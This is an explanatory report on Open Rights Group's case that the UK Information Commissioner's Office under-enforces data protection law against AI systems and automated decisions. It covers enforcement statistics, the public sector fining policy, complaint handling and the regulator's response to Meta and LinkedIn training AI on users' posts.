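# Open Rights Group's criticism of the UK Information Commissioner's Office as an AI regulator

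## Who regulates AI in the UK, and why does Open Rights Group object?

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Successive governments have left existing regulators to deal with AI under the laws they already enforce. When an AI system uses information about people, the main regulator is the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Open Rights Group (ORG), a British digital rights campaign, argues that the ICO seldom enforces the law, leaving people in the UK with little protection against AI systems and automated decisions.

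ORG, founded in 2005, campaigns on privacy and free speech online. It is a membership organisation with local groups across the country, and Jim Killock is its executive director. In 2022 it reported over 20,000 active supporters in *ORG response to the DCMS policy paper*, a submission to the ministry then in charge of digital policy. Responding to government consultations is a large part of ORG's work, along with research reports, petitions and complaints to the regulator.

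The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the regulator until 30 September 2026, when the Information Commission, which is led by a board, took over its functions and powers. The Commission enforces freedom of information law, which gives the public access to official records, and data protection law, mainly the UK GDPR, which the UK kept from EU law after Brexit and has since amended. It also handles complaints from the public and publishes guidance. It regulates companies, charities, ministries and police forces.

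### Why data protection law covers AI

The UK GDPR applies to any use of personal data (information about an identifiable living person), whatever the technology. A developer who gathers web pages, photographs or medical records to train an AI model will usually gather personal data with them, and needs a lawful basis for doing so. An employer who uses the model to score job applicants is profiling them, which the UK GDPR defines as automatically evaluating aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work.

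Acting on the score can also trigger the rules on automated decision-making, which means making decisions about people by computer with no meaningful human involvement. Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUA Act) loosened the rules, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right not to face such a decision if it had legal or similarly serious effects. Even where an exception applied, a person could usually ask for a human review and contest the result.

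The protection has two gaps. The UK GDPR doesn't cover a system that uses no personal data, and its special rules on automated decisions stop applying once an official plays a meaningful part, even if that official is acting on a machine's recommendation. Privacy International, another campaign group, argues in *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, its September 2026 submission on data regulation and AI, that once personal data has gone into an AI system, the organisation responsible may no longer be able to identify what it holds. People would then find it hard to use their rights to see, correct or erase that data.

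When an organisation breaks these rules, or looks likely to, the regulator can choose among measures of very different weight:

- a warning that a planned use of personal data is likely to break the law;
- a reprimand, which is a written finding that an organisation broke data protection law, and which orders nothing and carries no penalty;
- an enforcement notice, which is a binding order to change or stop a use of personal data;
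- a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches.

The ICO can also demand information and carry out compulsory audits while it investigates. A ministry has no turnover, so its maximum fine is £17.5 million. For an AI system, an enforcement notice may matter more than a fine because it can take the system out of use. The ICO doesn't need an AI statute to use these powers, and the law gives it wide discretion over which to choose. ORG objects largely to how it has used that discretion.

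### Principles without a statute

Ministers first described the sector-led approach in a July 2022 policy paper. Existing regulators would apply general AI principles, with no AI statute. Ministers confirmed this approach in a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023. The government planned no new laws, and regulators were to apply the principles through their existing powers and supply the detail themselves, according to *What does the UK's white paper on AI propose* (2023) by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The ICO was one of these regulators. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had already begun consulting on AI in finance in October 2022, according to Inside Global Tech's *UK government adopts a pro innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023).

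*Governance of AI*, a later report by MPs, lists the policy's five principles. An AI system should be safe, secure and robust. Its workings should be as open and explainable as the setting requires. It should treat people fairly, and somebody should be accountable for it. The fifth principle, contestability and redress, means that a person can challenge a harmful outcome and have it put right. None of the five is law, so a company that ignored them would break no rule unless it also broke an existing statute. Ministers said in 2023 that they expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have regard to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but they have not done so.

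The government chose to rely on existing regulators because it thought they would judge the risks in their sectors better than a new regulator would. It wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, since the same software may be harmless in a shop and dangerous in a hospital. It also worried that a detailed statute would burden businesses, especially small ones, and soon become outdated. In *AI regulation* (2023), the UK government planned a central function within government to coordinate the dozen or so regulators and evaluate the framework. In *Response to the UK’s March 2023 White Paper*, Sanchez-Graells and colleagues at the University of Bristol disputed the claim that this model was proportionate and clear and made good use of regulators' existing skills.

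In early 2024 ministers asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI, and the ICO published its strategy that April. It argued that data protection law already contains most of what the White Paper called for. Fairness, transparency, accountability and security are all legal duties under the UK GDPR, and people's rights over their data, including the right to challenge some automated decisions, at least partly cover contestability. The ICO therefore planned to apply the principles mainly by explaining and enforcing existing law.

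This is a good answer to the objection that the principles are empty. An employer that profiles its staff unfairly breaks the UK GDPR whether or not it knows about the White Paper. But the answer works only if the ICO enforces the UK GDPR.

### ORG's objection

ORG had made its case before the White Paper appeared, in its 2022 submission on the policy paper. It argued that regulators need a "statutory footing" to justify and enforce what they do. The government was asking regulators to put principles into practice while declining to create the rights and duties that would give those principles force, and ORG thought this unworkable. In a blog post on the submission, *UK Government failing on AI regulation*, ORG said more bluntly that regulators would implement the principles "if ever", and at their own discretion.

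If the principles are not legally binding, protection has to come from the statutes that regulators already enforce. For personal data, that means the UK GDPR, which the ICO enforces. People whom an automated system has treated unlawfully can in theory go to court, but they need money and have to know that an automated system was involved. Most people will therefore depend on the ICO. If it responds to breaches with advice and reprimands, organisations have little to fear from breaking the law, and the principles that rest on that law have no force either.

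ORG repeated a complaint it had made about the ICO's policy on regulatory action, that a regulator is not business-friendly if it leaves offenders unpunished, because law-abiding firms then face unfair competition. It cited the government's own guidance on the growth duty, a regulator's legal duty to consider economic growth when it exercises its functions. Under that guidance, regulators need to deal with non-compliance because it harms legitimate businesses and discourages them from spending money on compliance.

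If the ICO enforced the UK GDPR vigorously, most people whose data passes through an AI system would have real protection without an AI statute, and a new statute would do little for them if the regulator were timid about enforcing it. The case for legislation is strongest where the UK GDPR's protections stop, and ORG pointed to both of the gaps described above, decisions with some human involvement and systems that use no personal data. According to ORG, the ICO was among those who had asked the government to extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions. Ministers instead proposed to keep Article 22 only for decisions that used sensitive data, in the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill), a Conservative reform that fell at the 2024 election.

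ORG also rejected the government's premise that binding rules hold innovation back. It argued that firms benefit from clear rules and that the public accepts new technology more readily when it trusts that someone is protecting its rights. It warned that British companies that built systems to weak domestic standards might find them illegal abroad. It also said that sector-by-sector privacy regulation in the United States had produced a patchwork of laws that quickly became outdated and protected people badly. These arguments are reasonable, but they do not settle the economic question because ORG offered no figures on investment or growth under strict and loose regimes.

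After the White Paper, ORG joined Liberty, Big Brother Watch, Child Poverty Action Group and others in signing Public Law Project's joint statement, *Key principles for an alternative AI white paper* (2023), which dealt mostly with AI in government. The signatories wanted a legal duty on public bodies to tell people when automation played a part in a decision about them, a compulsory public register of the tools in use, and published risk assessments. They wanted ministers to consult the public before deploying a new tool, and Parliament to ban uses that threaten fundamental rights. They also called for a specialist regulator with the power to audit public sector tools on its own initiative, arguing that existing regulators "lack statutory powers and financial resources".

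That objection applies only partly to the ICO. Whatever its finances, it has had powers to audit, issue binding orders and impose fines, and it can use them against public bodies. ORG has argued both that regulators lack powers and that they don't use the powers they have, which are separate criticisms.

### The demand for an AI law in 2026

Labour took office in July 2024 and promised in that month's King's Speech to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). More than two years later, it had introduced no AI bill. When a peer asked in early 2026 how the government would build human rights into its regulation of AI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the UK already complies with its human rights obligations (Parallel Parliament, 2026,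 *Digital Technology*).

On 3 September 2026, ORG published a report on the use of AI by public bodies, written by Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott, an associate fellow of the Bonavero Institute of Human Rights at Oxford. Open Rights Group's announcement, *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI*, puts the number of current public contracts for AI at about 1,500 and their reported value at £3.35 billion. Mackenzie-Gray Scott found little sign that those developing these systems had taken account of data protection, equality and human rights law. He warned that departments risk becoming dependent on a few large American suppliers, and that AI systems can in effect make policy out of public view. He argued that a court ruling against a particular system does not deal with the technology's wider problems.

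ORG addressed its demand for regulation to Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, and Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs wrote forewords in support. The finding on data protection is also relevant to the ICO. Public bodies already have to follow the UK GDPR, but under the ICO's "public sector approach", its policy since 2022 has been to fine them only in the most serious cases.

Eleven days later a cross-party committee of MPs and peers reached a similar conclusion about the law. It had begun its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. Computer Weekly reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told one session that AI in the UK is regulated "only incidentally and not well". The ICO gave evidence in February 2026 with Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Equality and Human Rights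 Commission. Computer Weekly counted at least 13 regulators with some remit over AI and none dedicated to it, and said the session showed a need for closer cooperation and more funding.

The resulting report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many regulators are responsible for some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them, so people who suffer harm may get no redress. The committee examined regulators' resources and technical expertise as part of the problem. It also treated the opacity of AI systems as a main source of risk, in effect disagreeing with one of ORG's more doubtful claims, made in 2022, that computers are deterministic and that anyone willing to bear the cost can always explain what they do.

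The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises the regulators' position most specifically in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the announcement accompanying the report. Existing laws apply mainly once someone puts an AI system to use, and they place responsibility on users rather than designers. Regulators have no power to test systems before release or block releases that pose unacceptable risks. The AI Security Institute, the government body that does test advanced models, has no statutory powers and depends on developers' cooperation.

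The committee therefore called for an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, and everyone in the supply chain would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to human rights. Parliament would ban some uses outright. According to Rijo, the ban would extend to very powerful systems that might escape human control, which goes well beyond anything in data protection law. The committee also wanted stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions, and warned that having a person in the process does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. A single independent body, set up by statute, would take complaints, monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

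This was valuable support for ORG because the committee had Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat and crossbench members and had heard from technology companies, regulators and the minister. Its main complaint is that regulators lack powers they would need before a system reaches the public. That supports the part of ORG's case about missing powers, but it is not evidence that the ICO was lax, because a regulator can lack such powers and still make full use of the ones it has.

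The committee gave the government two months to reply, until 14 November 2026. That date passed without an answer, and on 1 December ORG published a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, from ten signatories, among them the heads of Big Brother Watch and Public Law Project. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) they ask for an AI bill that would, at a minimum:

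1. place mandatory obligations on those involved at every stage of an AI system's life;
2. prohibit AI technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights;
3. guarantee an independent oversight body with the capacity, power and resources to ensure accountability;
4. ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the UK has signed but not ratified;
5. include no exceptions or exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

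The first four demands closely follow the committee's recommendations. The signatories do not say which exemptions the fifth refers to, but ORG has challenged one before. In 2021, it and the3million, a group for EU citizens in Britain, persuaded the Court of Appeal that the immigration exemption in the UK's data protection law was unlawful. The letter does not mention the ICO or the Information Commission, but its third demand suggests that the signatories would not be content to leave AI to existing regulators.

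As of early December 2026, the government had published no reply to the committee. Privacy International, which gave evidence to the inquiry and signed the letter, noted in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline had passed "with no commitments".

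## Does the regulator's record show too little enforcement?

ORG made its fullest case against the ICO's record in *ICO Alternative Annual Report* (November 2024). In it, Ohrvik-Stott, Killock and delli Santi reviewed the enforcement actions listed on the ICO's website from April 2023 to March 2024. They excluded one freedom of information notice and sorted the other 83 actions by type and recipient.

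| Recipient | Fines | Enforcement notices | Reprimands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 1 | 2 | 28 | 31 |
| Companies | 22 | 20 | 7 | 49 |
| Charities and similar bodies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 23 | 23 | 37 | 83 |

Most of the actions against companies concerned nuisance marketing, which the ICO regulates under separate rules on cold calls, spam texts and junk email. Under these rules, it often fines a company and orders it to stop at the same time, so one offender can appear in the table twice. ORG counted only eight actions against companies under the UK GDPR. The ICO's largest fine of the year, £12.7 million, was against TikTok for using the data of children under 13 without their parents' consent.

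ORG's figures are careless in places. The text gives 21 fines against companies and the table 22. The summary mentions four data protection fines against companies, but the list at the back has only TikTok's, and ORG describes a reprimand to the Bank of Ireland and an order to Serco Leisure as fines. ORG also gives the Ministry of Defence's fine as £300,000 instead of £350,000, and the fine the ICO first proposed for British Airways as £163 million instead of £183 million. It inferred 642 investigations from the share of reported data breaches the ICO had looked into, whereas the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *ICO Annual Report* (2024), gives 285 concluded civil investigations. These mistakes don't all help ORG's case, since extra fines and investigations make the ICO look busier than it was.

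The ICO's own figures are not much more consistent. For the same year it reported three UK GDPR fines, 26 marketing fines and 31 reprimands, according to David Erdos, a law professor at Cambridge, in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25* (2025). ORG's list has two, 21 and 37. The ICO's annual report counted ten enforcement notices under data protection law, but a person who sent the ICO a freedom of information request in 2024 could find only three of them on its website. The ICO also corrected its count of marketing notices from 26 to 25, in *Corrections and clarifications related to the 2023/24 Annual Report and Financial Statements*. Erdos called the year's figures "troublingly inconsistent" in *Does the Information Commissioner Empower You through Information and Action* (2024). The exact totals are unreliable, but on either count the ICO issued no more than three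 UK GDPR fines that year.

### Enforcement since 2024

The ICO took formal action much less often in the following year, and then imposed some of its largest fines. The figures below come from its annual reports, mostly as cited by Erdos and in *The ICO at a turning point* (Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), an article by Stephenson Harwood lawyers.

| | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
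| UK GDPR fines | 3 (£13m) | 2 (£3.8m) | 8 (£32.4m) |
| UK GDPR enforcement notices | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Reprimands | 31 | 9 | 7 |
| Marketing fines | 26 (£2.59m) | 9 (£0.89m) | 10 (£1.45m) |
| Share of breach reports leading to an investigation | 6% | 3% | 2% |

UK GDPR investigations fell from 285 to 43 in 2024-25. The ICO fined two organisations under that law that year, the Police Service of Northern Ireland and the software company Advanced, according to SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25*. URM Consulting's *Analysis of Enforcement Action by the ICO in 2025* shows that the combined number of fines, reprimands and enforcement notices fell from 62 in calendar year 2024 to 31 in 2025.

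Erdos doubts that a shortage of money explains the decline. The ICO has about 1,000 staff, and he thinks it is probably the best-resourced authority of its kind in the world. Its income reached £111.9 million in 2025-26, according to the ICO's *Financial Report* (2026). Erdos blames the ICO's internal culture and a Commissioner who had publicly opposed using his powers in full.

The fines of 2025-26 are evidence that the ICO will take on large companies. *Objective 1* (2026), a chapter of the ICO's annual report, records fines of £14.47 million for Reddit, which used children's data unlawfully, and £14 million for Capita, an outsourcing company whose security failings let attackers remove nearly a terabyte of data. Those two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the year's UK GDPR total. Fines for the year, including marketing cases, came to £33.8 million, of which £18.3 million was still under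 appeal in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026). Bishop and colleagues could not tell whether the increase in fines marked a change of direction or whether several investigations had happened to end in the same year. Meanwhile, the ICO closed 91% of breach reports with informal advice.

None of these numbers measures compliance. Few fines could mean that organisations obey the law or that the regulator is negligent. The ICO prefers to cite changes in behaviour, and cookies are its best example. In November 2023 it warned 53 of the UK's 100 most popular websites that they faced enforcement unless they made it easy to refuse tracking. By May 2026, according to the ICO, 99% of the top 1,000 sites passed its checks, and it had sent preliminary enforcement notices to 20 that didn't. A count of fines would miss this achievement.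 But the ICO achieved it by systematically checking large sites and threatening those that failed, and it doesn't treat most breach reports that way.

The numbers are better evidence of an offender's risk of facing formal action. Reprimands fell by about 70% in 2024-25, and investigations fell even faster. If the ICO had been replacing fines with gentler measures, reprimands should have risen as fines fell. An organisation that broke the UK GDPR that year had little reason to expect a formal response. The ICO's record also falls well short of what the law envisages. Erdos cites the UK GDPR's preamble, which guides how courts read the law and calls for penalties for any infringement that is more than minor.

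Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues suggest, with some sympathy, that defeats in court have made the ICO cautious. In 2023 a tribunal struck down parts of its enforcement notice against Experian, a credit reference company, finding that the ICO had "fundamentally misunderstood" the results of the company's use of people's data. The ICO then lost its appeal. After these defeats, the ICO may reasonably want stronger cases, but that hardly justifies issuing fewer reprimands, which recipients can't appeal.

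### The argument over fining public bodies

In June 2022 John Edwards, who had become Information Commissioner that January, wrote an open letter to public authorities announcing a two-year trial of the public sector approach, under which only the most serious cases would lead to fines. He doubted that fines deter public bodies. He also argued that fining a hospital or council reduces the budget for services used by the victims of the breach, so that "people affected by a breach get punished twice". If a ministry were fined, most of the money would go back to the government's own account.

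ORG replied that reprimands were not changing behaviour. Its best evidence concerns subject access requests, which people make to see the data an organisation holds about them. Plymouth City Council, Devon and Cornwall Police and Dorset Police had backlogs dating from 2018, and some people in Plymouth waited up to two years for an answer. Six years after the backlogs began, the ICO sent each organisation a "final reprimand". ORG wanted the law to limit the ICO to one reprimand per organisation, with stronger action for any later breach.

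Some of ORG's other examples of repeat offending don't support its argument. West Midlands Police repeatedly confused the records of a crime victim and a suspect, and once visited the wrong child's school. But the force made those errors between 2020 and 2022, and the ICO didn't reprimand it until 2024, so they can't be evidence that the reprimand failed. The Ministry of Defence had a further breach, of military personnel records, a few months after the ICO fined it, which if anything suggests that fines don't deter breaches.

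ORG had a stronger case on charities, because Edwards's argument gives no reason to treat a charity more harshly than a ministry. A fine on a charity also takes money from the people it serves, and a charity can't replace that money with taxes. Yet the ICO fined the Central Young Men's Christian Association in April 2024 and Birthlink, a Scottish charity, in June 2025. Birthlink had to pay £18,000 for destroying about 4,800 records, including irreplaceable letters and photographs from birth parents.

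After reviewing the trial, the ICO decided in December 2024 to keep the policy. The ICO says that in November 2025 it published clearer definitions of the bodies covered and of when it may fine them. The next month it fined Police Scotland £66,000 for extracting the entire contents of the phone of a person who had reported an alleged crime. In January 2026 it signed a memorandum with the government, in which the government promised a central data protection team, new training for all civil servants and a yearly public statement.

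The ICO also reports progress with Scottish councils, although slightly more than half still answer fewer than 90% of subject access requests on time. It says its latest evidence suggests that interventions work best when they give organisations certainty and build their skills, but it put off publishing the details until 2026-27.

### The two Afghan leaks

In 2021 the Ministry of Defence disclosed the identities of 245 Afghans who had sought refuge in the UK from the Taliban. The ICO fined the ministry £350,000 in December 2023, after reducing the penalty from £1 million partly because of its public sector approach. Edwards said the full sanctions of the law were necessary for breaches "so egregious that they put people's lives at risk".

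In a far larger leak in 2022, the ministry exposed the data of almost 19,000 applicants for relocation, putting up to 100,000 people in danger, including the applicants' families. A court order kept the leak secret until July 2025. Erdos recounts that when it became public, the ICO made clear it had no plans to fine the ministry, issue an enforcement notice or publish a reprimand. The ICO had overseen the ministry's own investigation but had not opened one itself.

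The ICO called the 2022 leak unacceptable but accepted the ministry's assurance that it had taken the steps needed to reduce the risk of another. The ICO said the case was difficult and involved an injunction and highly classified information. It has since reviewed which of its staff may need higher security clearance.

In November 2025 more than 70 signatories wrote to call for an inquiry into the ICO. They focused on its decision not to investigate the ministry over the 2022 leak, according to CyberMaterial's *UK privacy enforcement activity drops*. Research by a refugee group and British academics, submitted to a parliamentary committee, had counted at least 49 people reportedly killed as a result of the leak. Mariano delli Santi, ORG's legal and policy officer, called the ICO's inaction "the final straw".

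Secrecy may explain the ICO's silence before July 2025, but it does little to explain why the ICO took no formal action afterwards. The argument that fines punish victims twice doesn't apply to a reprimand, which takes no money from the services they use. By the standard Edwards set in 2023, the 2022 leak was a stronger candidate for a fine than the leak he had punished.

### What happens to a complaint

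In 2018 Jim Killock, ORG's executive director, and Michael Veale, an academic, complained to the ICO about real-time bidding, in which a website auctions advertising space while a page loads and sends information about the visitor to many potential buyers. In its own policy work, the ICO found widespread breaches of the law in the industry. By November 2024 it had still taken no enforcement action over the bidding system, according to Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues. The ICO's work on cookies has since made tracking easier to refuse, but it hasn't settled what bidders may do with the data of people who accept.

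Killock and Veale took the ICO to the Upper Tribunal, which held that the regulator may stop handling a particular complaint and use it to inform a wider investigation of the industry. The Court of Appeal gave the ICO more latitude in 2023. Ben Delo had complained about a company's response to his subject access request, and the ICO told him that the company had probably complied and closed the case. The court ruled that the ICO must receive and consider every complaint, but has broad discretion over whether to investigate further and may stop once it has formed a view on whether a breach is likely.

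ORG reads *Delo* more narrowly than the ICO does. In ORG's January 2026 *Response to the ICO call for views on enforcement procedural guidance*, delli Santi argued that the ICO won because it had no evidence of wrongdoing, and that the judgment does not let it ignore a complaint when such evidence exists. The draft guidance would have let the ICO decline to investigate if the harm seemed too small, the matter was not a priority, or the organisation had promised to improve. ORG thought that turning a case down for lack of harm was probably unlawful. It wanted the ICO to accept promises only when the breach had already stopped and was unlikely to happen again.

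In much of its response, Open Rights Group asks for fixed criteria where the ICO had written "may". These would make the regulator easier to hold to account. But if the ICO had to investigate fully whenever it saw evidence of a breach, it would need many more investigators or far fewer complaints.

Complaints to the ICO rose from 39,721 in 2023-24 to 42,315 in 2024-25. When it consulted on changing its system, the ICO (2025) forecast between 45,000 and 55,000 for 2025-26, but it received 76,743, according to its *Performance overview*. Responses had slowed before that surge. The share of complaints that the ICO answered within 90 days fell from about 85% to 30% in 2024-25, when complaints grew by only 6.5%, and then to 27.4% in 2025-26.

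The ICO attributes the growth in complaints to greater public awareness of data rights. Erdos (2025), in *Cause for Complaint*, thinks organisations probably neglect the law because the ICO rarely acts, which gives people more to complain about. He accepts that this needs more research. Both explanations could be true, and complaint totals alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

Campaigners often compare the number of complaints with the number of sanctions. Good Law Project's *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026), a statement by a group that campaigns through the courts, reports over 220,000 complaints in six years and fewer than seven fines a year. In 2025-26 the ICO took 17 formal actions under the UK GDPR, counting fines, reprimands and enforcement notices, or about one for every 4,500 complaints. This ratio doesn't measure a complainant's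 chance of success, because several of the fines followed cyber-attacks, some complaints have no merit, and the ICO can resolve others by advising the organisation.

In February 2026 the ICO adopted a framework for deciding which complaints deserve a closer look. Its staff consider how much harm the person suffered, whether vulnerable people are involved, how many others are significantly affected, and whether the issue fits the ICO's priorities or the public interest, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). They grade harm with the help of examples:

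- **Low:** an employer answers a subject access request two days late and leaves out a document, then apologises and supplies it.
- **Moderate:** an organisation wrongly tells a potential employer that someone has a criminal conviction, and corrects the error within a month.
- **High:** a school accidentally emails a child's medical details to all parents.

If a complaint does not meet the criteria, the ICO may record it "for information purposes" without contacting the organisation. It may look again if complaints about the same organisation pass a threshold (the consultation's example was six in two months). In *ORG response to Consultation on the ICO's approach to data protection*, Open Rights Group objected that the number of complaints is not a rational basis for deciding whether to investigate one. The threshold seems especially ill-suited to automated decisions, because people rejected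 by a faulty system may never learn of the fault.

The ICO answered its critics in *The overall approach* by promising to investigate every complaint "to the extent appropriate", the UK GDPR's wording, and to concentrate on the most serious. It rejected the warning that organisations would take advantage, although at least one respondent had cited research suggesting that the certainty of enforcement matters more to compliance than its severity.

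Killock then threatened to take the ICO to court. In *Proposed claim for judicial review* (2026), his solicitors, Mishcon de Reya, accepted that the ICO may choose how far to investigate. They argued that *Delo* still requires it to look closely enough at a complaint to say whether a breach is likely, and that it can't do this by categorising the complaint by the harm involved. They also relied on an EU judgment that a regulator that finds a breach must take corrective action except in exceptional cases. Such judgments no longer bind British courts, but the courts generally still follow them on data protection.

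The ICO replied that its initial screening counts as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources, Computer Weekly reported. Good Law Project, which joined ORG in the challenge, overstated the case when it publicly claimed that the ICO shelves any complaint of low or moderate harm, because the framework has other grounds for taking up a complaint. The solicitors' argument doesn't depend on that claim, since a breach can be clear even when the harm is slight.

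As of 13 June 2026 Good Law Project had not sued, but said it would if the ICO kept using the framework to ignore valid complaints. On 19 June a new legal duty took effect that requires organisations to handle data protection complaints themselves. They must acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, investigate it appropriately and tell the person the outcome (ICO, *New data protection complaints law now in force*, 2026). The ICO expects this to settle more disputes before they reach it.

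## What has the regulator done about AI systems?

ORG tested the ICO's approach to AI by complaining about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train AI on its users' posts and photos. The privacy group None of Your Business (noyb) complained to regulators in 11 EU countries, and on 14 June Meta paused its plans in both the EU and the UK. Meta had agreed to a British request to pause, according to the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024), but European regulators were also pressing it. The pause was not binding, so ORG still complained to the ICO in July.

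### Consent or "legitimate interests"

Meta needed a lawful basis for the training and relied on "legitimate interests" rather than asking for consent, which people must actively give and can later withdraw. Legitimate interests allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if it passes three tests: it has a legitimate purpose, it needs the data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. People can object, but anyone who misses the notice or does not complete the form is included.

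Open Rights Group (2024) complained on behalf of five of its own staff who use Meta's services, and argued that Meta failed all three tests. Meta's privacy policy gave the purpose as developing and improving "artificial intelligence technology". ORG objected that this was a tool and not a purpose, just as an aeroplane is a way to get to Paris and not the aim of the trip. Meta's wording could cover a photo filter, a credit score or a hiring tool, while the ICO's own guidance told developers to define their interest specifically.

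On the second test, ORG thought it very unlikely that any purpose required almost all the data of all UK users, of any age and with no attempt to disguise identities, when other developers had managed with much less. On the third, it cited rulings in which the EU's highest court had rejected the blanket retention of communications records, even for fighting crime. ORG argued that if this was disproportionate, using far more data to improve a chatbot was too. Meta had also indicated that objections would apply only to future use of the data, so people could not remove their data from a trained model.

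Some of the data was also "special category" data, such as information about health, politics or sexuality. The UK GDPR gives this data extra protection, and legitimate interests alone can't justify using it. ORG argued that Meta had no reliable way of separating it from the rest.

The argument about purpose is the strongest of these, because nobody can judge whether data is necessary for an unstated purpose. ORG's argument that making money is not a legitimate interest was weaker. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is lawful, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors. The other two tests for legitimate interests still apply.

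ORG wanted a full investigation, an immediate halt to the training while it went on, an order requiring opt-in consent, and a fine.

### Meta resumes, and the ICO closes the complaints

On 13 September 2024 Meta announced that it would go ahead with training AI on UK users' posts. Nation.Cymru's *Meta to begin training AI on public posts* reported that Meta would use public posts, comments, photos and captions from adults' accounts, notify users in its apps and direct them to a simpler objection form. This plan was narrower than the one described in Open Rights Group's complaint, which had assumed that Meta would include posts shared only with friends. But the group's *ICO fails UK Meta users* criticised the addition of comments and said Meta had still not explained how users could have their data deleted after training.

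The ICO (2024) said it would monitor Meta but had "not provided regulatory approval for the processing". Twelve days later O'Callaghan (2024), the ICO's head of public affairs, replied to ORG's complaint, writing that the ICO had noted it "to inform our work in this area", was confident in its approach and would be happy to meet.

By November the ICO had closed the complaint, along with several from the public. According to Open Rights Group's *ICO's failure to enforce is putting the public at risk*, the ICO said it had "engaged" with Meta but would not give details, citing a section of the Data Protection Act that restricts what it may disclose about organisations. ORG complained that Meta's 166-word notification linked to the objection form through a single word. It also pointed to more than 600,000 people who had posted a hoax "Goodbye Meta" message, believing it would keep their pictures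 out of AI training. The posts show that many users misunderstood how to object, but not how far Meta's notices caused the misunderstanding.

The ICO had won changes that made objecting easier, but it had not answered the complaint's main question, whether Meta could lawfully rely on legitimate interests at all. That October, *The ICO is leaving an AI enforcement gap in the UK* (delli Santi, 2024) suggested two reasons: a formal decision would have given a rich company something to appeal against, and it would have committed the ICO to a reading of the law that might conflict with the EU's.

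In December 2024 the ICO published its conclusions from a consultation on generative AI. Developers could rely on legitimate interests to train models on data scraped from the web if they overcame several hurdles, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *The ICO's consultation on generative AI*. The ICO had therefore taken a position on the law in general, but it did not publicly apply that position to Meta. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), it also reported "a serious lack of transparency" about training data across the industry and asked developers to do better.

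ORG also applied its argument about unfair competition to AI training. Delli Santi argued that large platforms gain an unfair advantage if they can train on their users' data without asking, while smaller rivals have to pay for licences. That is plausible, but a consent rule would only reduce the advantage, because Meta could still ask tens of millions of British users.

### LinkedIn, and the comparison with Europe

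The BBC reported in *LinkedIn suspends AI training using UK user data* that LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had opted users around the world into AI training by default. In *LinkedIn is latest social media company to process data for AI*, Open Rights Group called on the ICO to act and noted that LinkedIn appeared to have left out European users. On 20 September 2024 the ICO announced that LinkedIn had suspended training on UK data after the ICO raised concerns.

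ORG correctly predicted that the suspension would be temporary. In September 2025, after a year's delay, LinkedIn decided to end it. LinkedIn offered UK users clearer information, a simpler opt-out and more time to use it, but those who objected still had to opt out. The ICO welcomed the changes in an update to *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024) and promised further monitoring.

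In the autumn of 2024, ORG could fairly say that EU regulators were doing more than the ICO. Meta's plans were still on hold in the EU. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large American technology companies for the whole EU, had taken the social network X to court over its use of posts to train AI, and X had agreed to suspend the practice. Delli Santi wrote that the ICO had been silent about X.

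Italy's regulator went further still. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data in ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country. ChatGPT returned about a month later with clearer notices, age checks and a way for people to object to their data being used for training. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. In January 2025 the regulator also ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop using Italians' data.

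But the contrast over Meta ended in May 2025, when the company began training on the public posts of adults in the EU, about eight months after announcing that it would resume training in the UK. It again relied on legitimate interests. The Irish regulator had reviewed the plan and got Meta to improve its notices, simplify its objection form and promise to report back. A higher regional court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training, accepting at that preliminary stage that Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

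LinkedIn followed the same course. In March 2025 it told the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, that it planned to train on European members' data from early November, within weeks of training resuming in Britain. The Commission identified risks and made recommendations, according to its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of this work and describes the advantages the Commission sees in supervising companies this way.

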